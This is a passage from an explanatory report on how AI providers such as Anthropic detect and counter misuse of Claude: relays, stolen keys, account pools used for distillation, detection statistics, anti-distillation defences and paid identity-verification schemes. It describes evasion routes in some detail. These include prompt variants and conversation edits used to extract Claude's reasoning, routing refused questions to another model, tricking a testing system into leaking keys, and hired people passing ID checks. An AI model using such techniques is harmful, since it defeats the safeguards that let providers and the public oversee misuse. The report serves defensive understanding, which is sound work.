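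The Iranian propagandists had three accounts, the Russian drone team had nine, and the Iranian security units had 16. A VPN or rented server hides a user's location, but he still has his own account, so the provider can follow his work from day to day. Such users don't need thousands of accounts, because a few long projects can give them what they want. Detection that looks for large groups of coordinated accounts would probably miss them.

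Many users revealed who they were in what they wrote. The Iranian users hid their network location but repeatedly named their cities, institutions and jobs in conversation, and their documents carried official branding. One user in a Chinese operation against religious groups said he was an information security officer for the state. These disclosures make the attributions more convincing, but they also suggest that the published cases lean towards careless people, since users who kept such details out of their prompts would have been harder to find.

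The cases vary widely in severity. The Yemeni cell test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours, apparently to find out why the rocket had failed. Anthropic says the cell already had a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude, so closing its accounts didn't end its work. The defence researcher's software ranked 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases and a command bunker. The intelligence writer's requests were far less serious, mostly for summaries of public information.

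In some cases, outsiders had found part of the operation first. The group All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the tip that exposed a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. In July 2026, Microsoft had described one of the Russian espionage group's techniques, an attack through hotel wifi. These sources help to confirm that the operations existed, but not how the operators got into Claude.

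In the best-known espionage case, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed a hacking operation that used Claude to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025. A year later, it described the campaign more cautiously as "suspected state-sponsored". How the group reached Claude is not publicly known, so the case is not evidence of the use of relays, proxies or any other particular route.

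Anthropic describes no evasion of its country rules in three other cases in the same report, so stricter location checks would probably not have stopped them. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites, a consultant in Mali used a single subscription to build software for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards, and a Kenyan marketer mass-produced political posts.

### Biologists behind relays

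Anthropic describes the routes in more detail in its five biology cases but withholds the countries and institutions, so nobody outside the company can check the cases. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm. The same research can help someone make a vaccine or make a virus more dangerous.

In May 2026, an automated filter blocked a grant application for research that would give the chikungunya virus new properties. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some of them at military institutions. The platform sent its traffic through American servers and used a service that doesn't retain the content of requests. The filter could still act on a request as it arrived, but an investigator would find much less afterwards than with an ordinary relay, where the provider can go back and read what customers asked.

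The platform's developers bought their own access to Claude through resellers and fake accounts. They also arranged for a competitor's model to handle questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator returned within days.

In another case, a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Anthropic traced the operator's logins to proxies shared with an account farm it had already banned. The case is close to the situation Qian warned about, in which someone with dangerous interests uses the same service as hobbyists and programmers. But it differs greatly from a terrorist asking for a weapon, because the applicant worked at a state-associated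 laboratory and the project aimed to weaken a virus.

An avian influenza researcher reached Claude through a rented American server, using an anonymous email address, and exchanged thousands of messages with it. Anthropic's filters kept that work on its weaker models, and the company judged that Claude's help was mostly clerical. In the remaining two cases, which involved venoms and toxins, Anthropic banned the users for evading its region restriction but didn't say how they had evaded it.

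Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This search gives a better idea of typical use than the five selected cases, though it too covers only activity that Anthropic could connect to an institution.

### Thieves who used other people's keys

The clearest examples of stolen keys being used are criminal cases. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys, and mixed his requests with those of the keys' owners. People linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. According to Anthropic, thieves can sell a stolen key, use computing at the owner's expense, and hide their activity under the owner's name.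 They can benefit in these ways whether or not they live in a restricted country.

Anthropic says brokers sell some stolen keys to fraudulent resellers, who use each key until its allowance runs out, and that these resellers increasingly use compromised access. Team Cymru had considered theft only a possible source of relay accounts. Anthropic is in a better position to know, but it doesn't say what share of relay traffic runs on stolen keys. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap "Claude" access that connected customers to a different model, stole their real Anthropic credentials and sold those to other resellers.

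Another Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its keys for several providers, then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. His stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. He targeted vendors because companies that test or build on unreleased models may have access that Anthropic does not offer the public. Anthropic says every attempt to reach the model failed and that he never got into its own systems.

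## How do providers detect accounts run by one operator?

Before a provider can attribute a campaign to a laboratory or a criminal, it has to work out which accounts are run by the same operator. Investigators infer this from weak signals, each of which could also come from an honest customer.

| Signal | What a pool may look like | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up data | Many accounts opened at once with throwaway email addresses | A class or company enrolling together |
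| Payment | One card behind many accounts | An employer or agency paying for others |
| Device and software | Identical settings on many accounts | A popular product with default settings |
| Timing | Accounts that take turns or work all night | A company's automated jobs |
| Volume | Steady use close to the limit | A keen programmer |
| Content | One prompt with small variations | A product that sends a fixed template |

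Providers can use sign-up data to look for linked accounts before those accounts send any requests. Okta, which runs sign-up and login systems for other companies, found more than 105,000 probable bot attempts to register with one AI video service between June 2023 and July 2026. They came from only 251 network addresses, an average of more than 400 each. Some sign-ups used disposable email domains, but the most common domain belonged to a popular Chinese email service. Okta thinks it highly probable that people in China were getting around regional restrictions, though Chinese speakers abroad also use that service.

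Discounts and free credits attract this kind of fraud. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because people exploited those routes most often to set up fraudulent accounts. Okta puts Anthropic's startup credits at $25,000 to $100,000, so one successful application can be worth far more than an ordinary free trial.

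### One prompt, hundreds of accounts

Providers have to compare accounts with one another because a prompt can look ordinary on its own. In February, Anthropic published an example that approximates prompts it had seen repeatedly. In it, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights supported by "complete and transparent reasoning". A student or an accountant could easily send this prompt, but variations of it revealed a campaign because they arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability.

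Suppose an operator spread 30,000 such requests evenly over 300 accounts. Each account would send 100, which a busy analyst might do in a week, so a monitor that examined accounts one at a time would have little to flag. If the monitor first grouped similar prompts across accounts, it would find 300 accounts sending almost identical prompts.

Anthropic has trained classifiers, programs that sort requests into categories, to detect signs of distillation. Some detect attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning, from which a student model can learn the method as well as the answer. Alibaba's campaign was easier to recognise than some because, according to Anthropic, its software added the same instruction to every request.

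A classifier that examines one exchange at a time can miss harm that isn't visible in the text. The dating-app studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play product, and no single exchange showed that the studio was deceiving people or charging them for messages. Anthropic says it often catches accounts like the studio's through their links to known proxy networks.

### Linking accounts

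Investigators can represent such links as a graph, with a point for each account and a line between any two accounts that share something unusual. If account A uses the same payment card as B, and B uses the same device as C, then A and C fall into one cluster even though they share nothing directly. Evidence about one account in the cluster is then relevant to the others. The shared proxies in the orthopoxvirus case were a link of this kind.

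A link between accounts is stronger evidence of a single operator when the trait they share is rare. Thousands of strangers can share a mobile carrier's IP address, so a graph built on IP addresses alone would link unrelated accounts. A shared payment card is better evidence, although an agency may pay for several clients with one card. A single false link may wrongly attach all of a legitimate company's accounts to an operator's pool.

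Behavioural fingerprinting compares how accounts act instead of what their owners entered at sign-up. Operators can buy new cards and phone numbers, but they often run the same software on every account. Anthropic says it has fingerprinting systems and tools for finding coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, but it hasn't explained how they work. The hidden code in Claude Code was apparently an attempt at fingerprinting, since Okta describes a system that looked for account abuse in Asian time zones. Anthropic serves Singapore and Taiwan, which keep the same time as Beijing, so a time zone is useful only with other evidence.

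Anthropic says it now tries to attribute suspicious activity to an organisation instead of banning proxy accounts one by one. Alibaba switched to a second pool of accounts when it lost its first, which is a good reason to take this approach.

### How many flagged accounts are really pooled?

A hypothetical provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 10,000 (1 per cent) belong to pools. Its detector flags 90 per cent of the pooled accounts, or 9,000, and 1 per cent of the legitimate ones, or 9,900. Only 48 per cent of the flagged accounts are pooled, so if the provider banned them all, it would ban more legitimate accounts than pooled ones.

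Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent would cut the number of legitimate accounts flagged to 990 and raise the pooled share of flagged accounts to 90 per cent. The provider could get the same result by adding a second signal that is ten times as common among pooled accounts as among legitimate ones (a likelihood ratio of 10). Before any test, the odds that an account is pooled are 1 to 99. The first detector has a likelihood ratio of 90 (90 per cent divided by 1 per cent), so a flag raises the odds to 90 to 99. The second signal multiplies them by ten, to 900 to 99, or a probability of about 90 per cent.

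| Test | Pooled accounts flagged | Legitimate accounts flagged | Pooled share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% caught, 1% false positives | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 90% caught, 0.1% false positives | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| First detector plus a second signal | 8,100 | 891 | 90% |

The last row shows the results if the second signal appears in 90 per cent of pooled accounts and 9 per cent of legitimate ones. Requiring both signals leaves another 900 pooled accounts undetected.

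The calculation also assumes that the signals are independent, meaning that an honest customer who triggers one is no more likely than other honest customers to trigger the other. In practice, many signals are correlated. Travel, for example, can explain both a foreign phone number and a network address that keeps changing.

As with proxied connections, flags are less reliable when pooled accounts are rarer. If only 0.1 per cent of accounts were pooled, the detector in the second row would flag 900 pooled accounts and 999 legitimate ones, so fewer than half of its flags would be correct. Even the provider doesn't know the true share, because it can count only the pools it has found.

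In October 2026 Anthropic claimed a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent for its distillation safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The newspaper doesn't specify whether the rate applies to requests or accounts. If it applies to requests and the errors fall evenly across customers, a customer who sends 10,000 legitimate requests could expect fewer than ten to be wrongly blocked.

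### Finding a campaign from its questions

Researchers have recently begun to test methods that look for extraction in combined traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, convert each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar queries get similar lists. They then compare 1,500 incoming queries with batches of past legitimate ones, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

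MMD² = average similarity within the new batch + average similarity within the old batch − 2 × average similarity between the two batches

The result is close to zero when both batches contain the same kind of traffic, and it rises when the new batch contains many queries unlike the old ones. Liu and colleagues set the alarm threshold by comparing legitimate batches with one another, so the method needs no examples of attacks.

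They tested the detector on 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones. It wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of legitimate batches and caught every batch in which attack queries made up a quarter, half or all of the traffic. Detection fell to 93.7 per cent when attack queries were 10 per cent of the batch, and to 59 per cent when they were 5 per cent. In the same test, an older detector, PRADA, wrongly flagged 7.3 per cent of legitimate batches and missed more than a fifth of the batches made up entirely of attack queries. But much of the traffic treated as normal came from academic datasets, such as film reviews and reading-comprehension questions.

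The method's false-alarm rate was higher when someone else tested it on real traffic, which changes from week to week. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) used WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A threshold meant to give 1 per cent false alarms gave 11.6 per cent.

Khilar, an independent researcher, proposes a monitor that looks for a group of accounts with unusually similar interests. It compares that group with the most similar groups from past weeks, because honest users can also resemble one another. For example, students with the same homework ask about the same problems, and one firm's software may send similar prompts from several accounts.

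Khilar tested the monitor by treating each anonymised network address in WildChat as an account and planting campaigns of 50 accounts, none of them unusually busy. In 17 weeks of data reserved for a final test, the monitor caught campaigns that used prompts from training datasets in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with about 2 per cent false alarms. In earlier tests, methods that judged each account separately had caught almost none. One version of the monitor also caught campaigns that mixed in ordinary people's prompts, as the 20,000-account network did, in 50 to 96 per cent of those 17 weeks.

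An alarm gave an investigator only some of a campaign's accounts to start from. In the earlier tests, 94 to 100 per cent of the accounts named in an alarm belonged to the campaign, but they made up only 12 to 31 per cent of its accounts. When Khilar supplied 30 per cent of a campaign's accounts as a starting point, a related method found 96 to 100 per cent of them. That test used information a provider wouldn't have, including the size of the campaign.

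The planted accounts also made up 14 to 50 per cent of the accounts in each test. When they made up 2.5 per cent or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable enough to use. In a service with 100,000 accounts, a pool of 50 would be 0.05 per cent. The high detection rates therefore don't apply to a search through all of a large provider's customers.

Even with better statistics, a provider can't distinguish a campaign from a legitimate group that behaves exactly like it. Khilar proves that the detection rate for such campaigns can't exceed the permitted false-alarm rate divided by the probability that such a group appears. For example, if a group like this appears in 20 per cent of weeks and the provider tolerates false alarms in only 1 per cent of weeks, it can catch at most 5 per cent of the campaigns that behave this way.

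A monitor that detects when several accounts move towards the same topic can also flag companies that are honestly testing a model. When Khilar simulated honest testers working through a standard set of school maths questions from three or ten accounts, the monitor raised an alarm in 79 to 80 per cent of weeks, about as often as it did for distillation. Providers therefore need other evidence to determine the accounts' purpose.

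In these tests, the copier gained less from campaigns that went undetected. Khilar trained a small model on 3,000 answers from each kind of campaign and measured how much it improved at school maths. Answers from campaigns that no detector caught produced at most 42 per cent of the improvement produced by answers from an easily detected campaign. A frontier laboratory trains much larger models on far more data, so the percentage may not apply there.

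### Finding a pool from its timing

A provider can also link accounts without examining their text. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, uses only the time each request arrived and the time its answer finished. Suppose that eight programs share 40 accounts and that each program waits for an answer before it sends another request. No more than eight accounts can be busy at once, and when one falls idle another soon starts. The number of busy accounts therefore stays unusually steady. Khilar measures this with a ratio:

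R = variance of the total number of busy accounts ÷ sum of the individual accounts' variances

Variance measures how much a quantity fluctuates. If accounts are unrelated, the variance of their total activity is about the sum of their individual variances, so R is about 1. R falls below 1 when accounts take turns, because a rise in one account's activity offsets a fall in another's. If exactly eight of the 40 accounts were busy at every moment, the total would never change and R would be zero.

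Timing works best when investigators already know part of the pool. Given 20 per cent of a pool's accounts, Khilar's method ranked the remaining accounts within 20 minutes and scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on several kinds of pool. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen pool account ranks above a randomly chosen outsider, so guessing would score 0.5. The tests covered an experimental service with 742 accounts and real production traffic with up to 3,069 accounts. In a service with a million accounts, even a score of 0.99 would leave about 10,000 outsiders ranked above a typical pool account, so a provider would still need other evidence to narrow the list.

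The production traffic also contained groups of 46 and 56 accounts with nearly identical request counts, which Khilar identifies as real relays. But searching that traffic for planted pools without starting from known accounts failed. Khilar also included a legitimate company that spread its work over ten of its own accounts, and the company's timing looked just like a campaign's.

Khilar also proposes an experiment that a provider could run. For each request on one account, the provider decides at random, with equal odds, whether to delay the end of the answer by a fraction of a second. If requests on another account then arrive late after the delayed answers but not after the others, one program is probably using both accounts. Because the delays are random, the provider can calculate how likely it is that the pattern arose by chance.

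Khilar's two studies are single-author preprints. Khilar recorded predictions in advance and reported those that failed (74 of 184 in the query study and 16 of 68 in the timing study), which makes the results easier to trust. But Khilar did not test either method on a provider's records of a confirmed distillation campaign.

Providers can also examine a model they suspect is a copy of theirs. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) proposes a test that relies only on a model's behaviour, and presents the work as a first step. Such a test might support an accusation of copying, but it couldn't identify the accounts that collected the answers.

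### Bans, limits and charges

When the evidence is uncertain, a provider can ask for more before closing an account. Anthropic says that signs of resale or use from an unsupported country can trigger an identity check, and that it bans accounts that fail the check. In the illustrative example, where fewer than half the flagged accounts are pooled, a check would be much fairer than an immediate ban, though it would still inconvenience 9,900 honest customers.

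When Anthropic is confident that requests belong to a distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. Khilar quotes Anthropic's claim that these bans come "often in less than two hours" after an account starts a campaign. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* adds that Anthropic caps the usage of persistent abusers, charges for blocked queries and uses a two-stage classifier. Like an additional independent signal, the second stage helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first.

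According to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September 2026, even when Claude generated no answer. This makes it more expensive to keep testing the safeguards. One laboratory had sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to find which would extract Claude's reasoning. Anthropic rejected most of them, but the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Honest customers can also be charged if the filter blocks their requests by mistake.

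Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence suggesting that the new methods have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. The Straits Times quotes a narrower claim, that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of Claude's reasoning. Distillers may still be collecting ordinary answers, and Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. Clubic notes that the result comes from internal evaluations and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the protections will keep working.

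### Making the answers less useful for training

Anthropic's other defences limit what a distiller can collect. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation that led to Claude's reasoning, because distillers had used these edits to expose that reasoning. Clubic reports that several developers had to change their software to fit the new restrictions.

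*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes altering a model's answers by changing the probabilities with which it chooses each next token, so that its reasoning remains useful to customers but is less useful for training a student model.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes a defence against distillers who pool answers from many accounts. Language models choose words partly at random, so similar questions sent through different accounts normally produce varied answers, which helps training. The method links the random choices across accounts. Each account gets answers just like those it would get without the defence, but the pooled answers contain less new information. In principle, the provider doesn't have to work out which accounts belong together.

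The evidence that altering answers stops distillation is weak. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine configurations of such defences on three benchmarks and found that most gave limited protection even against the simplest attacker. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) used Savani and colleagues' method as a case study and found that whether it counted as effective depended on how many queries and how much data the attacker was assumed to have, and on how the attacker used the API.

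Anthropic has announced both visible and hidden interventions. In June, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that Fable 5's interventions against distillation attempts would be visible to the user. A separate safeguard against using Claude to develop competing models would make the model less effective without notifying customers, who might not know there was a change to appeal against. Anthropic estimated that this safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

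### Sharing what investigators find

Anthropic shares technical indicators, such as the domains and addresses an operator uses, with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. This can expose an operator whose activity looks small to any single company. The dating-app studio used several companies' models for different tasks, so Anthropic told the other providers what it had found. It also published some of the studio's domains and a network address, and gave Apple and Google details of how the apps got through store reviews.

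A company that receives an indicator decides how to act on it. Okta told Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, about a reseller that was hiding its server behind Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the reseller's site, but by 16 July 2026 it had declined to act against another domain the reseller used.

Indicators can also become outdated. In another reseller's documentation, Okta found a sample answer with an identifier that pointed to Google's cloud platform. When Okta tested the service, the answers no longer contained that identifier. If one provider mistakes a legitimate company for a pool and shares its details, the company could also lose service from other providers.

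### Traffic the provider sees only in part

MITRE notes that relays mix traffic from different accounts and cloud platforms, which makes abuse hard to detect. If an operator splits 3,000 accounts equally among a provider's own API and two cloud platforms, each company has the sign-up and payment records for only 1,000 of them. A card used on one platform may link to a device used on another, but no company can find that link from its own records.

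Cloud companies also offer their own promotions, which model developers don't control. In July 2026 Amazon offered new customers $100 in credit to spend on AI models, and another $100 for completing certain activities. Okta found a reseller openly explaining that it bought accounts holding such credits and added them to its pool. The fraud took place on Amazon's sign-up page, so Anthropic could act only once the accounts began using Claude, or if Amazon passed on a warning. Aggregators create a similar problem, because one aggregator account may serve thousands of legitimate users and a few pools.

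Zero-data-retention terms, like those in the chikungunya grant application case, also stop a provider from comparing prompts across accounts over several days, because the provider has to keep some record of the prompts to do so. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that it needed basic data retention to identify misuse, but hospitals and law firms may have good reasons to refuse it. If the terms let the provider keep timestamps, timing analysis could still help, because it doesn't require the text of the prompts.

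Okta recommends measures that make accounts harder to pool, such as replacing permanent API keys with access tokens that expire quickly and using passkeys, which are login credentials tied to a device. Okta says it hasn't yet seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud campaign it tracks. But Okta sells these systems, and fraudsters may have had little need for passkeys while most services accept an email address.

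### Wrongful bans and appeals

Users banned from Claude can appeal to Anthropic. Between July and December 2025 they filed about 52,000 appeals, and Anthropic reports that about 1,700 succeeded, or roughly 3 per cent. These figures cover bans of every kind, so they don't show how often Anthropic mistakes a legitimate customer's account for one in a pool run by a single operator.

The share of appeals that succeed doesn't measure how often bans are wrong. Many wrongly banned people may never appeal, while an operator with thousands of accounts can appeal every ban. Anthropic also reviews its own decisions, so an honest customer whose account resembles those in a pool could lose an appeal for the same reason Anthropic banned the account.

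A company that spreads its work over ten accounts can produce contracts and invoices and explain what its software does. Someone whose agency paid for his account and a stranger's with the same card may not know which link led to the ban. If the provider identified the link, he could contest the ban more easily, but someone who does run many accounts would learn from the same explanation which signal to remove.

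Anthropic has a financial reason to avoid false positives, since every wrongful ban loses it a customer. But according to The Tribune, the company says it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks, giving up significant revenue. That suggests it will accept considerable losses to stop distillation, though it doesn't show how many of those it turned away were honest customers.

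## What does an identity check prove?

When Anthropic suspects an account and asks its holder for identification, it needs to know whether the document is genuine, whether the person it belongs to is present, whether that person controls the account, and whether that person is the end user. Passing the check may answer only some of these questions.

An identity check can correctly identify someone who has nothing to do with the requests later sent from the account. Suppose a broker pays a woman in an Indonesian village to take a selfie holding her own identity card. The provider correctly identifies her because the card is real and belongs to her, but the broker holds the password, and a programmer in Shanghai will use the account.

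| Evidence | Genuine document? | Holder present? | Holder controls the account? | Holder is the end user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | No document involved | No | Shows only that someone could read one message | No |
| Payment card | Shows only that the card works | No | Shows only that someone could pay with it | No |
| Photo ID with live selfie | Yes, unless a forgery gets through | Yes, unless a fake face gets through | At most, at the time of the check | No |
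| Company verification | Yes, for the registration | Only if a representative also shows ID and a face | Shows that someone may act for the company | No, since staff or customers write the requests |

Requiring a selfie makes a large difference, because a photo ID alone shows only that someone has the card, and that person could be a thief or a relative. Company verification is also limited, because a registry entry shows that a company exists but not whether it does any business of its own.

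### Whom the providers check, and when

Claude became the first major AI chatbot with ID checks when Anthropic announced them in April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026). Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may be asked to verify their identity when they access certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. They need the physical ID document, and Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. The list doesn't include the organisation's owners, although Anthropic's ownership rule depends on who they are.

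Some people in unsupported countries have never faced an identity check. Qian mentions in her acknowledgements that she uses Claude from mainland China without triggering one. Roman Dushkin, who runs a company in Russia, told Kommersant (*Нейросеть ввела паспортный контроль*) that he had kept his access through several waves of blocking, perhaps because he had never supplied any documents. One of his employees lost an account and opened another. If a barred person can start again that easily, failing a check doesn't keep him out.

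OpenAI applied ID checks to organisations first. In April 2025, it planned to offer some future models only to organisations that a person had verified with a government ID, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*. Each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, so one willing person could have verified about four a year. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, as of October 2026, a person can verify only one account or organisation, and repeated attempts may lead to blocked access. An operator who wants 100 verified organisations therefore needs 100 people. Anthropic's verification page mentions no such limit.

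OpenAI may also compare a company's details with official business or tax records and ask for proof that the applicant is authorized to act for the company. A customer who isn't approved keeps their existing access but can't get further details about the decision. The check therefore mostly determines who gets additional access at OpenAI, whereas failing Anthropic's check can also lead to the loss of an account.

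Help Net Security wrote in April that ChatGPT didn't require such verification, but OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that any individual user may occasionally have to provide a copy of a government ID. OpenAI may have introduced these checks later, or they may be too rare for most users to have noticed.

Anthropic uses Persona, an identity verification company, to run its checks. Persona collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic can view the records through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but says it doesn't copy or store the images. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them, but its verification page doesn't give the period. OpenAI's page on organisations doesn't cover storage.

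### Vetting for the strongest cyber capabilities

Both companies ask for more than proof of identity when a customer wants help with security work that their filters would otherwise block. Finding a flaw takes the same skills whether the customer plans to repair it or use it to break in, so knowing the customer's name isn't enough.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to its most capable model through Project Glasswing. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced plans to expand a second route, the Cyber Verification Program. A newer model in the same line is also available only to vetted organisations, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes it as highly capable in both cybersecurity and biology research.

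An organisation applies to the Cyber Verification Program once, and its administrators then decide which staff get access. The organisation supplies identifying details, a description of its security work and a statement that it has the required security controls. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days and places each applicant in the highest tier it qualifies for. Independent researchers can apply only for the Defense tier.

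The programme also has conditions that apply after approval. By default, members may work only on their own organisation's code, products and infrastructure, plus some independent bug-hunting. Work for outside clients needs a separate application. Anthropic also requires members to let it retain data so it can look for misuse, except for some organisations that were already exempt. Retention avoids part of the problem Anthropic had with the platform serving biologists, where it had no stored requests to review.

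OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, which governs its Daybreak programme. OpenAI limits it to authorised defensive work on systems the customer owns or has permission to test. Approved customers get fewer automatic refusals, but OpenAI still restricts requests that could cause real harm. OpenAI split the programme into two tiers when it launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security tasks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Daybreak Blue covers defensive tasks, and Daybreak Red adds more advanced defensive work and some offensive work.

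OpenAI also tries to establish who controls the account. IT Brief New Zealand reports that individuals who use OpenAI's most permissive cyber models must turn on stronger account security, while organisations can instead attest that their staff log in with a phishing-resistant method. These measures should stop many thieves who have only a stolen password, but they do not prevent an approved employee from pasting in somebody else's question.

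Unlike an ordinary ID check, vetting still gives an investigator the customer's stated purpose. If a company says it will test its own software and then spends a week probing someone else's servers, the provider can see the mismatch without knowing who typed the requests. But the applicant provides both the description and the statement about security controls, so vetting works best when the provider compares them with what the customer later does.

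### The people who get paid to open accounts

In December 2026, Francis Cheng, a technology journalist based in Hong Kong, published an investigation of Indonesians who open Claude accounts for buyers in China. Cheng interviewed two of these workers, some brokers and two Chinese customers, and checked where the brokers had been. A shot in one broker's video of a recruiting trip matched a river bend in East Java, and a photograph in another post came from a restaurant on Sumatra.

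One of the workers, a 24-year-old woman, answered an offer on X. She opened an account and bought a subscription using an email address and payment card that the brokers supplied. She earned 16,000 rupiah, about a dollar, which she estimated was 3 per cent of her monthly income. The other, a university student, did the job herself and then recruited about 20 people. Each completed job paid 30,000 rupiah to the recruit and 20,000 to her, about three dollars in total. Neither woman knew who would use the accounts.

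Since the brokers supplied the email address, the worker may never have controlled the account she opened, and the buyer may not control it either. One of Cheng's customers, an AI researcher, paid 1,250 yuan (about $190) for a Claude account that came with a Google login. Google told him the password had already been changed, and he never got into Claude.

The interviews are good evidence that people open accounts for strangers, but weaker evidence that those people pass a full identity check. The student said that a face check appeared on some devices and that the job ended if it failed. She didn't tell Cheng how many of her recruits had faced one, and the other woman mentioned only opening the account and paying. The evidence for completed checks comes mainly from people who sell them. One broker told Cheng that he arranges checks for individuals, who bring him one or two accounts, and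 for operators of relays and account pools, who bring batches.

Advertisements show that sellers expect demand. On 8 November, Siberaman, an Indonesian cybersecurity research site, reported finding 28 listings by 16 sellers offering help with Claude's ID checks. A price-tracking site marked 17 of the offers as in stock, starting at 65 yuan (about $10). One seller offered a choice of IDs from Bangladesh, the Philippines, Kenya or Indonesia. A count of listings doesn't measure how many accounts were sold, and several sellers may depend on the same brokers.

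Others who looked into the trade couldn't confirm any sales. HK01's *Claude實名驗證催生灰色產業 帳號商疑赴印尼農村找大媽刷臉註冊* reports that Siberaman's researchers viewed one advertisement directly but found no proof that the seller had completed a sale, and nothing linking the seller to the recruiting trip. A widely shared photograph of village women with their phones beside them doesn't prove a sale either. Cheng found no verifiable buyer reviews at one shop that rents out accounts, and no data on how long the accounts stay open.

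The sellers don't promise that accounts will last. One told buyers not to expect a refund if Anthropic closed an account straight after verification, and another, quoted by HK01, guaranteed that the first login would work but not that the account would escape a ban. Anthropic presumably closes enough accounts to make a broader guarantee expensive. Its later detection may therefore be catching accounts that the identity check can't.

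### An older trade with a new customer

The same networks had already passed identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. The broker who told Cheng about batches had arranged checks for exchanges and token sales before he took Claude orders, and said it was mostly "the same people overseas doing the work". Another person in the trade wrote that people in the same village had done such checks for the exchange Bybit a year earlier.

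Cheng traces the practice back to 2019, when Chinese reporters watched an investor in Beijing pay 600 yuan (about $90) for somebody else's identity documents. By December 2024, recruiters in Indonesian Facebook groups were offering 30,000 rupiah ($1.88), which Cheng calculates as about 98 per cent less. But that compares a buyer's price with a worker's pay. It's fairer to compare buyers' prices, which fell almost 90 per cent, from 600 yuan to 65 yuan for the cheapest Claude listing, though the two purchases were for different services.

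Intermediaries may also use people from countries other than Indonesia to pass identity checks. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* reports that intermediaries in Russia charge users 4,000 to 5,000 roubles and pay a small fee to citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, whom they find on building sites, to verify the accounts in the users' place. The report relies on a single Telegram channel, so the claim still needs confirmation.

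*Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026) reports figures from Persona, which analysed more than 27 million selfies that companies in various industries had rejected as fraudulent in the first half of 2026. Of these, 86.2 per cent involved a fake image or another imitation, and 76.5 per cent of the attempts didn't involve AI-generated images. These figures cover attempts to fake a person's presence. Persona has no reason to reject the selfie of a villager who shows her own face next to her own card, so the figures can't show how common people like her are.

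In September, Persona introduced a tool for re-examining completed checks that look suspicious. That could help, because evidence that an account holder was hired often appears after the check. If 50 people from one district verify accounts within a week, and those accounts then all work on software in Chinese, the provider has good reason to look again, though a foreign company hiring Indonesian programmers could produce a similar pattern. Whether Anthropic uses the tool is not publicly known.

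Company checks have the same weakness. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* reports that resellers have signed corporate contracts through shell companies, including some in the United States. DT Next was citing a South Korean newspaper, which was citing The Information. If the claim is right, a shell company could show a real registration and director, and the provider would still not know who writes the requests.

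### What banks do after checking the passport

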